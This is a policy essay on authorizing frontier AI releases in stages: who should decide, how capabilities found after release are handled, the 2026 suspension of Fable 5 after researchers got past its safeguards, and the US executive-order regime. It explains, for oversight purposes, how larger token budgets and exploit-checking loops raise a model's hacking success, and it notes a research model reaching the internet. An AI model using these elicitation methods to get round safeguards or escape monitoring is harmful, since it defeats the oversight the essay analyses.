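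### Whether China's filing is an authorization

China's rules come closer to prior approval. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies have waited for officials to finish considering the file before launching, which makes filing more like approval than notification. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after the authorities had cleared it.

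The filing works much like an authorization for public launch. It isn't staged, because the measures exempt research and internal use that involve no service to the public, and they don't provide for a series of decisions to widen access as evidence comes in. The system also grew out of online content control, so a model could satisfy it by refusing politically sensitive questions and still be good at finding security flaws.

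### Auditors, regulators and security agencies

An independent auditor could check a developer's evidence without profiting from the release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded assessors can understand the evidence and work quickly, but the company can stop inviting them. Auditors would be more independent if a regulator assigned them and paid them from a levy on developers. Even then, auditors are better placed to establish facts than to decide how much risk the public should accept.

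A civilian regulator has a better claim to make that decision, because legislators can set its aims and courts can review its reasons. Aviation shows that such an agency can become competent. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA's process with a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024. An AI regulator would start with much less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents. The regulator would at first depend on the companies for staff and methods, which would put it at risk of capture. Its decisions might also come too late to be useful, for example if it took six months to decide on a model that its maker replaced after five.

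A security agency can use classified information that the others can't. OpenAI concedes in its framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But the same agency would be a poor judge of whether a chatbot harms lonely teenagers. It may also want a model's hacking skills for itself, which would give it reasons other than safety to keep them from everyone else. A company can hardly contest a refusal based on secret evidence, a problem that the American decisions of 2026 also raise.

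| Decider | Capture | Expertise | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Developer with duties to report | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails; penalties come after the expansion |
| Independent auditor | Passes only if someone else appoints and pays it | Passes | Passes | Fails unless a law provides one |
| Civilian regulator | Passes at first, but could fail later | Fails at first | Fails without a deadline | Passes |
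| Security agency | Fails if it wants the model for itself | Passes on weapons and hacking only | Passes in emergencies | Fails if the evidence is secret |

No decision-maker passes all four tests, but one body can decide when to widen access and another when to narrow it. Speed matters most for narrowing. When a research model at OpenAI reached the internet in September 2026, monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later. No government office is likely to act that quickly. Widening can wait a few weeks, so independence and a right of appeal matter more than speed.

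For Heron, the company could therefore narrow access at any time without asking, and the regulator could order it to. Only the regulator could widen access, using logs checked by an auditor it had appointed. The security agency would advise on weapons and hacking by a fixed date. If it objected, it would give the company a summary of the objection, which the company could answer. If the agency missed the date, the regulator would decide without it.

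## Capabilities discovered after release

Once Heron is approved for public release, the regulator has no later stage to withhold. If someone then discovers that Heron has a dangerous ability, the regulator has to rely on the authorization's rules for retesting the model, reporting incidents and narrowing access. These rules can work fairly well when a safeguard proves weak or when users make a model more capable, but they work badly when a model has had a dangerous ability all along and a criminal finds it first and tells nobody.

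### Five kinds of late discovery

People describe quite different events as the discovery of a new capability:

| What comes to light | Example with Heron | What has changed since approval |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that tests did not draw out | Heron could always break into a company's network, but testers stopped each attempt too early | Nothing about the model |
| An ability that an enhancement added | A customer builds software that lets Heron check and correct its own attacks | The tools around the model |
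| A weak safeguard | A researcher rewords a blocked request, and Heron answers it | What people know about the safeguard |
| A new use of a known ability | Fraudsters use Heron's polite business writing to impersonate bank staff | How people use the model |
| A change in the world | A laboratory begins making DNA to order without checking its customers, so advice on genes becomes more dangerous | Conditions outside the model |

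*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides risks more simply into those that the pre-release assessment missed and those that arise when someone improves a model already in use. The longer list is more useful to a regulator because the remedies differ. For example, a stronger cybersecurity classifier fixes a weak safeguard but does nothing about the bank fraud.

It can be hard to distinguish an ability that testers missed from a later enhancement. Users found that early language models solved more problems when told to reason step by step. The ability was already in the weights, but testers could hardly have used a technique nobody had thought of. A workable rule is to ask whether competent testers could have drawn out the ability with the methods available at approval. If so, the tests were inadequate, and other approvals based on them may also be unsound. If not,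 the regulator only has to reconsider the models that the new technique improves.

Outside events can make a model dangerous even if the model itself hasn't changed. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company's filters prevent misuse for six months, until another developer's model leaks and people use it to write attacks that get past them faster than the company can fix the filters. Few developers promise to watch for such events. Stelling and colleagues gave 10 of 12 companies' safety frameworks 10% or less for monitoring outside risks, such as attackers' capabilities.

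### Abilities that tests did not draw out

Testers can miss an ability by stopping too soon, since they usually cap the number of tokens an AI agent may use on a task. AISI measured the effect of this cap with two simulated cyberattacks, one of 32 steps against a corporate network and one of seven steps against an industrial control system. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Getting this improvement required no special technical skill.

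With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack, up from 1.7 for GPT-4o. The best single run in the study completed 22. A regulator worried about a determined attacker should pay more attention to the best run than to the average, because the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

In March 2026, AISI reported that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Suppose Heron completes 25% of a set of attacks at the testers' budget, and each doubling adds 5 percentage points. An attacker who uses 16 times as many tokens has doubled the budget four times, so Heron would complete 45%. If the regulator considers anything above 40% too dangerous for the public, Heron would pass the test but exceed that limit at the attacker's budget.

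Under the same pattern, each further 5 points costs twice as much to discover as the last, so testers will run out of money before they reach the top of the curve. AISI also cautioned that it had too few samples to estimate the true success rates precisely.

The problem extends beyond cybersecurity. In July, AISI published results from seven benchmarks in fields including software engineering, mathematics and healthcare, and concluded that tests with a fixed budget can systematically understate what agents can do. The Decoder reports that newer models gained disproportionately from larger budgets. A regulator that kept the same budget every year would therefore underestimate each generation of models by more than the last.

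*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets helped more on some benchmarks than on others. They made little difference on a healthcare benchmark, perhaps because the model either knew the answer or did not. The study used only one simple type of scaffolding, so the researchers regard their results as a conservative lower bound on what larger budgets could achieve.

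*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain agent tasks, in which elicitation methods, such as scaffolding, affected results much more than the choice of model version did. This weakens a common argument for approving a new version quickly, that it scores only slightly higher than one already released. If testers drew out little of what either version could do, the small difference in scores is weak evidence of how dangerous the new one is.

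Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded the trend, with results near 100%, and began to exceed the limits of the tests. For the February estimate, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the largest budget in its simulated attacks.

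### Abilities that users add

Some of the most effective additions that customers can make to a model after release are simple. AISI's researchers let agents summarise their earlier work to make room for more, and resubmit an answer after a failed attempt. Customers will also try more elaborate methods that the researchers did not, such as exploring several approaches at once and using a second program to pick the best.

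A program that checks answers can turn an unreliable model into a reliable one. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 10% of attempts. A customer's software can run each exploit against a test computer and discard the failures. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, though the model's weights and its score on a single attempt have not changed. This method suits hacking because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. It helps much less with designing a pathogen, where checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work.

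Sometimes the developer adds the ability without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its cap on requests per hour because customers ask for more. Agents that used to stop after a few minutes can now run continuously, and someone uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The old cap had protected the public, although the company had never considered it a safeguard. If a regulator approved Heron with a volume cap, it should therefore require new tests with agents before the company raises the cap, even if the cap was originally meant to spread server load.

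### What a margin and repeated tests can catch

A regulator can allow for abilities that testing missed by setting the cutoff for release below the score it considers dangerous. In the example above, the danger level is 40%, and attackers can spend 16 times as much as the testers (four doublings), which adds 20 points to the score. The regulator should refuse public release to any model that scores above 20%. If it expects new tools to add another 10 points within the year, the cutoff falls to 10%.

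A safety margin takes effect before any harm occurs, which matters most for an ability that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone uses it. But it works only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure. A wide margin also keeps harmless models off the market, and the regulator has to guess how much future tools will add to a model's abilities. The regulator could narrow the margin for developers that test with larger budgets, which would give them a reason to pay for better tests.

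Repeated assessment addresses capabilities that the margin did not cover. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before every large update. Each new assessment would account for recent enhancement techniques, and the developer would promptly tighten the restrictions if the model moved into a higher risk class.

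If assessments happen every three months, a technique that appears at a random time would go unassessed for six weeks on average and three months at most. Fable 5 had a successor after five months, so it would have had only one such assessment while it was Anthropic's newest model. If testers reuse the same attacks and token budget, a lightweight assessment is also likely to miss whatever the full one missed and give false reassurance.

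*Certified Safe* comes closer to solving this. After approval, the regulator and the developer would periodically test the model together, using the most advanced elicitation and enhancement techniques available. This could reveal abilities that the first tests missed or that new tools had added. The proposal sets no interval, so a busy regulator might let the tests lapse. It would be sensible to require them at fixed intervals and whenever a new technique substantially improves a comparable model.

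*Certified Safe* recommends testing models before approval with the elicitation methods that users will have in the planned deployment. If customers cannot fine-tune Heron, for example, testers need not fine-tune it either. This saves money and represents approved use fairly, but it is a poor guide to what a thief could do with the weights, so the regulator should ask for at least one test without those limits.

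### What incident reports can catch

Reports from users, hosts and outside researchers are more likely to reveal new uses and weak safeguards. *Certified Safe* would require developers to report near misses as well as actual harm. Its example of an incident is a day in 2010 when automated trading briefly wiped $1 trillion off American shares. Everyone in the market could see that something was wrong, but the victim of a burglary planned with Heron would have no reason to suspect an AI model.

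O'Brien and colleagues suggest drawing on more sources, including news reports, hacker forums, regular tests and the model's own inputs and outputs. But staff who receive thousands of false alarms begin to ignore them, so developers would have to keep adjusting their monitoring to reduce false alarms without missing real incidents.

Someone also has to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Every company scored 10% or less on this point, and most scored zero. A regulator could require each red team to spend part of its budget on open-ended exploration, in which the testers choose their own targets. This would still depend on the testers' imagination, but it would let them look beyond biology, cyberattacks and other dangers that are already widely tested for.

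### Corrections after a discovery

O'Brien and colleagues divide the deployment corrections available to a developer into five groups:

| Correction | Examples | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or admit only an approved list | The developer can identify the people causing harm |
| Restrict frequency | Cap requests, users or the number of apps | Harm grows with the volume of use |
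| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, stop fine-tuning, limit how long the model can work alone | The danger comes from one identifiable ability |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | The model is dangerous only in certain settings |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, disconnect the hardware, or bar its return until an independent review | Nothing narrower would work |

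A developer can combine these restrictions. If Heron turned out to help people design pathogens, the company could filter biology answers for the public, end fine-tuning for everyone, and keep full access for outside auditors studying the problem. These changes would not affect a bank that used Heron to sort its mail.

These corrections work best if the developer has prepared them. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance which events will trigger a response, who may order it, and what customers will use in the meantime. In their example, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or to design a harmless organism by methods that would also work for a dangerous one. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation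 of the model until it solves the problem.

Some of these decisions should be automated, since a person cannot read and block an answer before the user sees it. People are needed for events that no rule anticipated. O'Brien and colleagues mention the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to halt production. Giving support staff a similar power might have helped Microsoft, whose representative received a complaint about its Sydney chatbot months before the public preview.

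The longer a model is in use, the harder it is to withdraw, because more people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when few people depended on either. If a hospital has built its admissions system on a model, a sudden withdrawal could harm patients. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and customers in the hospital's position agree beforehand on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A developer that withdraws a model also loses money and may lose customers to less careful competitors, so it has reasons to hesitate even when it has a plan.

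None of this applies to weights that people have already downloaded, so the safety margin at approval for an open-weight model has to cover every capability discovered later.

The measures catch different kinds of discovery. Corrections detect nothing themselves, so the last row shows what they could do once somebody had found the problem:

| Measure | Missed ability | Enhancement | Weak safeguard | New use | Change in the world |
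|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at approval | Partly | Partly, if someone foresees it | No | No | No |
| Assessment every three months | Only with better methods | Yes, after a delay | If it includes new attacks | If assessors study real use | If assessors look beyond the model |
| Re-testing with the newest methods | Often | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Incident reports | Only after someone uses it and others notice | Only after someone uses it and others notice | Yes | Yes | Partly |
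| Deployment corrections | Block the ability | Cut off the tool or cap requests | Repair it, or narrow access meanwhile | Ban the use and close accounts | Narrow access or withdraw the model |

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model that had been on sale for three days. The events followed quickly on one another:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
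| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, early afternoon | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from both models |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
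| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return to a group of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order relied on export controls and also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

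Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy then raised the matter on a White House call arranged for another purpose, and officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

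When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had only allowed routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution, and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

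Anthropic had a stake in this result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

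If Anthropic is right, Amazon found a weakness in a safeguard in June rather than a new capability, and the ability it protected was already available elsewhere. The most useful check would have been to try Amazon's method on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, because success there would have made the finding far more serious.

### The government's case

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. By that reasoning, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered more than the same gap in GPT-5.5's, because Fable 5's underlying model could do more damage if someone widened the gap.

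There is a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Attackers often start with a narrow method and extend it, and a government that waited for a universal jailbreak might learn of it only after it had been used to harm people. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

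Officials also said they had tried a milder course first. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's source said officials had mentioned a national security threat without giving details. Both accounts may be true, since officials could have asked for urgent action without explaining the evidence well enough for the company to judge it.

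In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that evaluation. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company improve them. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did agree, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

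Anthropic fixed the reported fault with a new classifier. It also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's statement, quoted by AEI. The public got somewhat better protection against one technique, but *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the returned model blocked basic biology questions and more programming tasks.

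### What written triggers would have done

The government had no intermediate step ready. Sources told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had hastily used a blunt instrument instead of a scalpel. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the public debate should have been about the lack of any rules for switching off such a model. An authorization could have supplied those rules on the day of release. For a reported jailbreak, they might have looked like this:

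| Finding | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a jailbreak | The company and the regulator both receive the method and try to reproduce it, on this model and others | 48 hours |
| It works, but other models on sale can do the same | The company repairs it while the model stays on sale | 14 days |
| It unlocks a dangerous ability that other models lack, or the tests are inconclusive | A weaker model answers all cybersecurity requests from the public | Until independent testers cannot repeat the jailbreak |
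| It unlocks many kinds of attack, or criminals are using it to cause serious harm | The company withdraws the public version | The regulator reviews the withdrawal every seven days |

Based on the facts Anthropic reported, Amazon's method would have fallen under the second row, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Anthropic trained the new classifier. If officials had doubted Anthropic's tests, the third row would have applied. Programmers would have had weaker help with security, but people using Fable 5 to translate a contract or analyse a survey would have noticed no change. Mythos 5's partners would have kept their access in either case, because getting past Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new.

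Restricting cybersecurity requests requires much less evidence than withdrawing the whole model. Suppose, as with Heron earlier, that a model brings the public 2 units of benefit a month. Withdrawing it for 19 days, as happened to Fable 5, loses about 1.3 units. If the jailbreak might otherwise cause 100 units of harm, withdrawal is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is above 1.3%. If restricting cybersecurity requests prevents the same harm and loses only a tenth of the benefit, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.13%. A regulator with a vague but serious suspicion could therefore restrict those requests at once and withdraw the model only on stronger evidence.

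Written triggers would also have prevented Anthropic from dismissing the report as minor on its own authority, because the regulator would have received the method at the same time and run its own tests. Companies have been reluctant to make such precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Since the suspension, Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to create a team that watches for reports around the clock. These commitments resemble triggers, but Anthropic decides when they apply.

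The table has its own weaknesses. Testers may not be able to compare several models in 48 hours, especially if the method takes skill to reproduce. A company and a regulator could disagree about which row applies, and a secret intelligence report might support using the last row while every public test supported using the second. The authorization should allow an emergency order in that case, but the order should expire after a week unless the regulator gives the company a summary of the evidence.

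The authorization also needs a trigger for unexpected abilities, because a list of triggers for jailbreaks would not cover an ability that nobody had named. Before release, the developer would record what it believes the model cannot do, along with the tests behind each belief. If anyone later showed the model doing one of these things, the developer would have to stop expanding the deployment, limit the relevant tools and repeat its main tests using the method that revealed the ability, perhaps within two weeks. The regulator would not have to wait for harm or prove that the developer had broken a rule.

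For Heron, the record might state that the model cannot complete a 32-step network attack with 100 million tokens. If a customer's software then enabled Heron to complete one, this would trigger the new tests, even if the attack was on a practice network. The rule would depend on people reporting what they found, so the regulator should offer rewards and protect researchers from losing their accounts. The regulator would still not learn of discoveries that criminals kept secret.

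## Government-approved releases in the United States in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on how officials should examine frontier AI models before release. Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A few weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two steps, following talks with officials. The resulting American practice is the closest thing to staged authorization so far, although the administration denies that it authorizes anything.

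### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. This process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed it.

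The second was a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" get the model early.

These provisions imply three stages, with government testers first, trusted partners next and everyone else last. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary in Just Security, points out that the 30 days come before the release to partners, although press reports described them as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner, set a length for the partner stage or provide a test for ending it. A developer and the government could agree to keep a model among a few partners indefinitely.

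Coverage depends only on a model's cyber abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

According to the same commentary, an early plan gave the government 90 days, and cutting this to 30 helped win over the industry. Thirty days is long enough for serious testing, since the UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards within hours. But it is very short for fixing the software flaws a model finds, because open-source maintainers already have a backlog. The order also created a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which may help more than the waiting period.

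One clause states that nothing in these provisions authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Another states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. If officials spent 60 days on a model, its developer would have no claim under the order, though in theory it could release the model anyway.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. Three days after signing it, Trump told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA is therefore judging models that the national security agencies want to use, a conflict of interest that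 a civilian regulator would not have.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone at launch. It showed officials the model in early June and expected that it might have to stagger the release. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

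The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. They used the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had told the government which companies were taking part, whereas Axios reported that officials had approved them. Approval, unlike notification, gives officials control over who can use the product. OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions.

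OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate customers could still get their work done. The second question was easier to study, because twenty vetted companies can quickly show that a classifier blocks ordinary debugging but reveal little about how criminals would use the model. To assess misuse, OpenAI relied mostly on testing. It had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks against its safeguards, and outside experts continued to attack them during the preview.

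Meanwhile CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran its own tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a public launch late on 7 July and released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview had begun. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The public therefore cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer, because the changes may have fixed a serious fault or may have been adjustments that OpenAI would have made anyway.

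Almost nothing is known about the government's criteria. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. In OpenAI's own assessment, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Nobody has said whether officials applied a similar test.

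The delay probably did little harm. Suppose GPT-5.6 was worth as much to the public as the invented model Heron, at 2 units of benefit a month, and the partners received none of that benefit. The thirteen-day delay would then have lost about 0.9 units. With the earlier figures for hidden danger (a 10% chance of 100 units of harm), the preview would be worthwhile if it had even a 9% chance of revealing the danger in time. OpenAI's complaint that the process kept good tools from users is therefore weaker than its complaint that the process was not repeatable, since a company that can plan for a two-week wait still cannot plan for rules it learns during the negotiation.

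### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. The next day it reviewed the document with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. However, 高 (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, relays reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

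Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it leaves out open models, so an American company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights.

The White House has withheld the framework, although The Next Web reports that only the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. Publishing the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and the name of the office that decides would not help an attacker. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and a detailed account of the results might show attackers what to try.

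Secrecy also favours the companies already involved. A smaller laboratory cannot tell whether its next model will be covered or how to apply for early access to another company's model. According to 高, no single office was in charge in August. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together, so even a company that wanted to comply might not have known whom to ask.

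Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release anything.

### The Accord and its deadlines

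On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.

Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House set dates for implementing the Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors could apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

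Good auditors could supply some of what the GPT-5.6 preview lacked, such as an independent record of what a developer changed and why. But the December deadlines apply to companies, not to particular models. Meeting them would not entitle a company to release a model, and they do not specify when a model should move from a few partners to the public. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, which weakens the auditors' independence unless the January standards address this.

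### Was it a staged authorization?

A staged authorization needs a regulator's permission at each step, and a conditional one lasts only while the developer keeps to stated limits. GPT-5.6's release had some of these features:

| Feature | What happened with GPT-5.6 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | No law required it, but OpenAI held back its launch at officials' request | Disputed |
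| Limits on the first stage | Around 20 companies, using the API and Codex | Yes |
| A separate decision before wider access | A public launch after more tests and meetings | In practice |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | None published, and OpenAI described the process as unfinished | No |
| Evidence from the stage itself | CAISI's tests counted; it is unclear whether the partners' experience did | Unclear |
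| Burden of proof on the developer | Officials supported a wide launch unless further testing raised concerns | Mostly no |
| Conditions that continue after release | None published | Not as far as outsiders know |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Neither | No |

The release was staged, but there is little sign that it was conditional. Once the model was public, no known rule required OpenAI to keep a particular classifier running or to tell CAISI about a new jailbreak. If someone had discovered a dangerous ability in August, officials would have had to negotiate again or resort to the same blunt measure they had used against Anthropic.

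OpenAI told Axios that the government had expressed support for its plan to launch broadly unless the extra testing raised concerns. If that is accurate, the burden of proof was on officials to find a problem.

Anthropic's models came closer to a real authorization in one respect, because the Commerce Department's June letter legally required a licence. They also returned in stages, starting with Mythos 5, but nobody had planned those stages before the models went on sale.

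### The dispute over licensing

The administration denies that it approves releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings are voluntary. The text of the order supports this account.

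Two companies faced government requests about frontier models in June. By the administration's account, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the export order followed. OpenAI accepted limits it disliked and launched its model publicly within two weeks. Two cases do not prove a rule, and officials might have treated a refusal by OpenAI differently, but a company would be reckless to assume so when answering the next request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quoted by 高, calls the result a "soft compliance" system, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

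Critics on both the right and the left had reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day the preview began, calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and argues that even the administration does not know what a company must do to satisfy it. OpenAI's experience supports the second point, since the company was still helping to design the process as it went through it.

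The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. It warns mainly of abuse: an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's product while a favoured competitor released its own. The article offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It argues instead that outsiders could not tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one, which is a strong objection to any approval system without published reasons.

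Adam Conner, who wrote that article, returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK institute, whose early tests of American models have produced some of the best public evidence about them. Because Conner wrote both articles, they should not count as independent support for the licensing charge.

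Just Security's commentary, published shortly after the order, focuses more on the companies' influence over the government. A voluntary scheme designed by officials and leading developers could suit both, because established firms gain protection and prestige as "trusted partners" while newcomers struggle to get in. OpenAI's protests in June suggest that at least one insider disliked the arrangement, though an established firm can object to a particular delay and still benefit from rules that its smaller rivals are not allowed to read.

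Others think the order was too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. This criticism is compatible with the licensing charge, because a government can lack the formal power to review every dangerous model and still have enough informal power to pressure the companies it chooses.

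The White House is right about the law, but its critics are closer to the truth about how the largest developers must behave. The arrangement still falls short of licensing, under which a company can usually read the conditions, show that it has met them, and challenge a refusal.

### Whether using a model is an export

So far, the government's power to stop a release comes from export-control law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence before exporting a particular item. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

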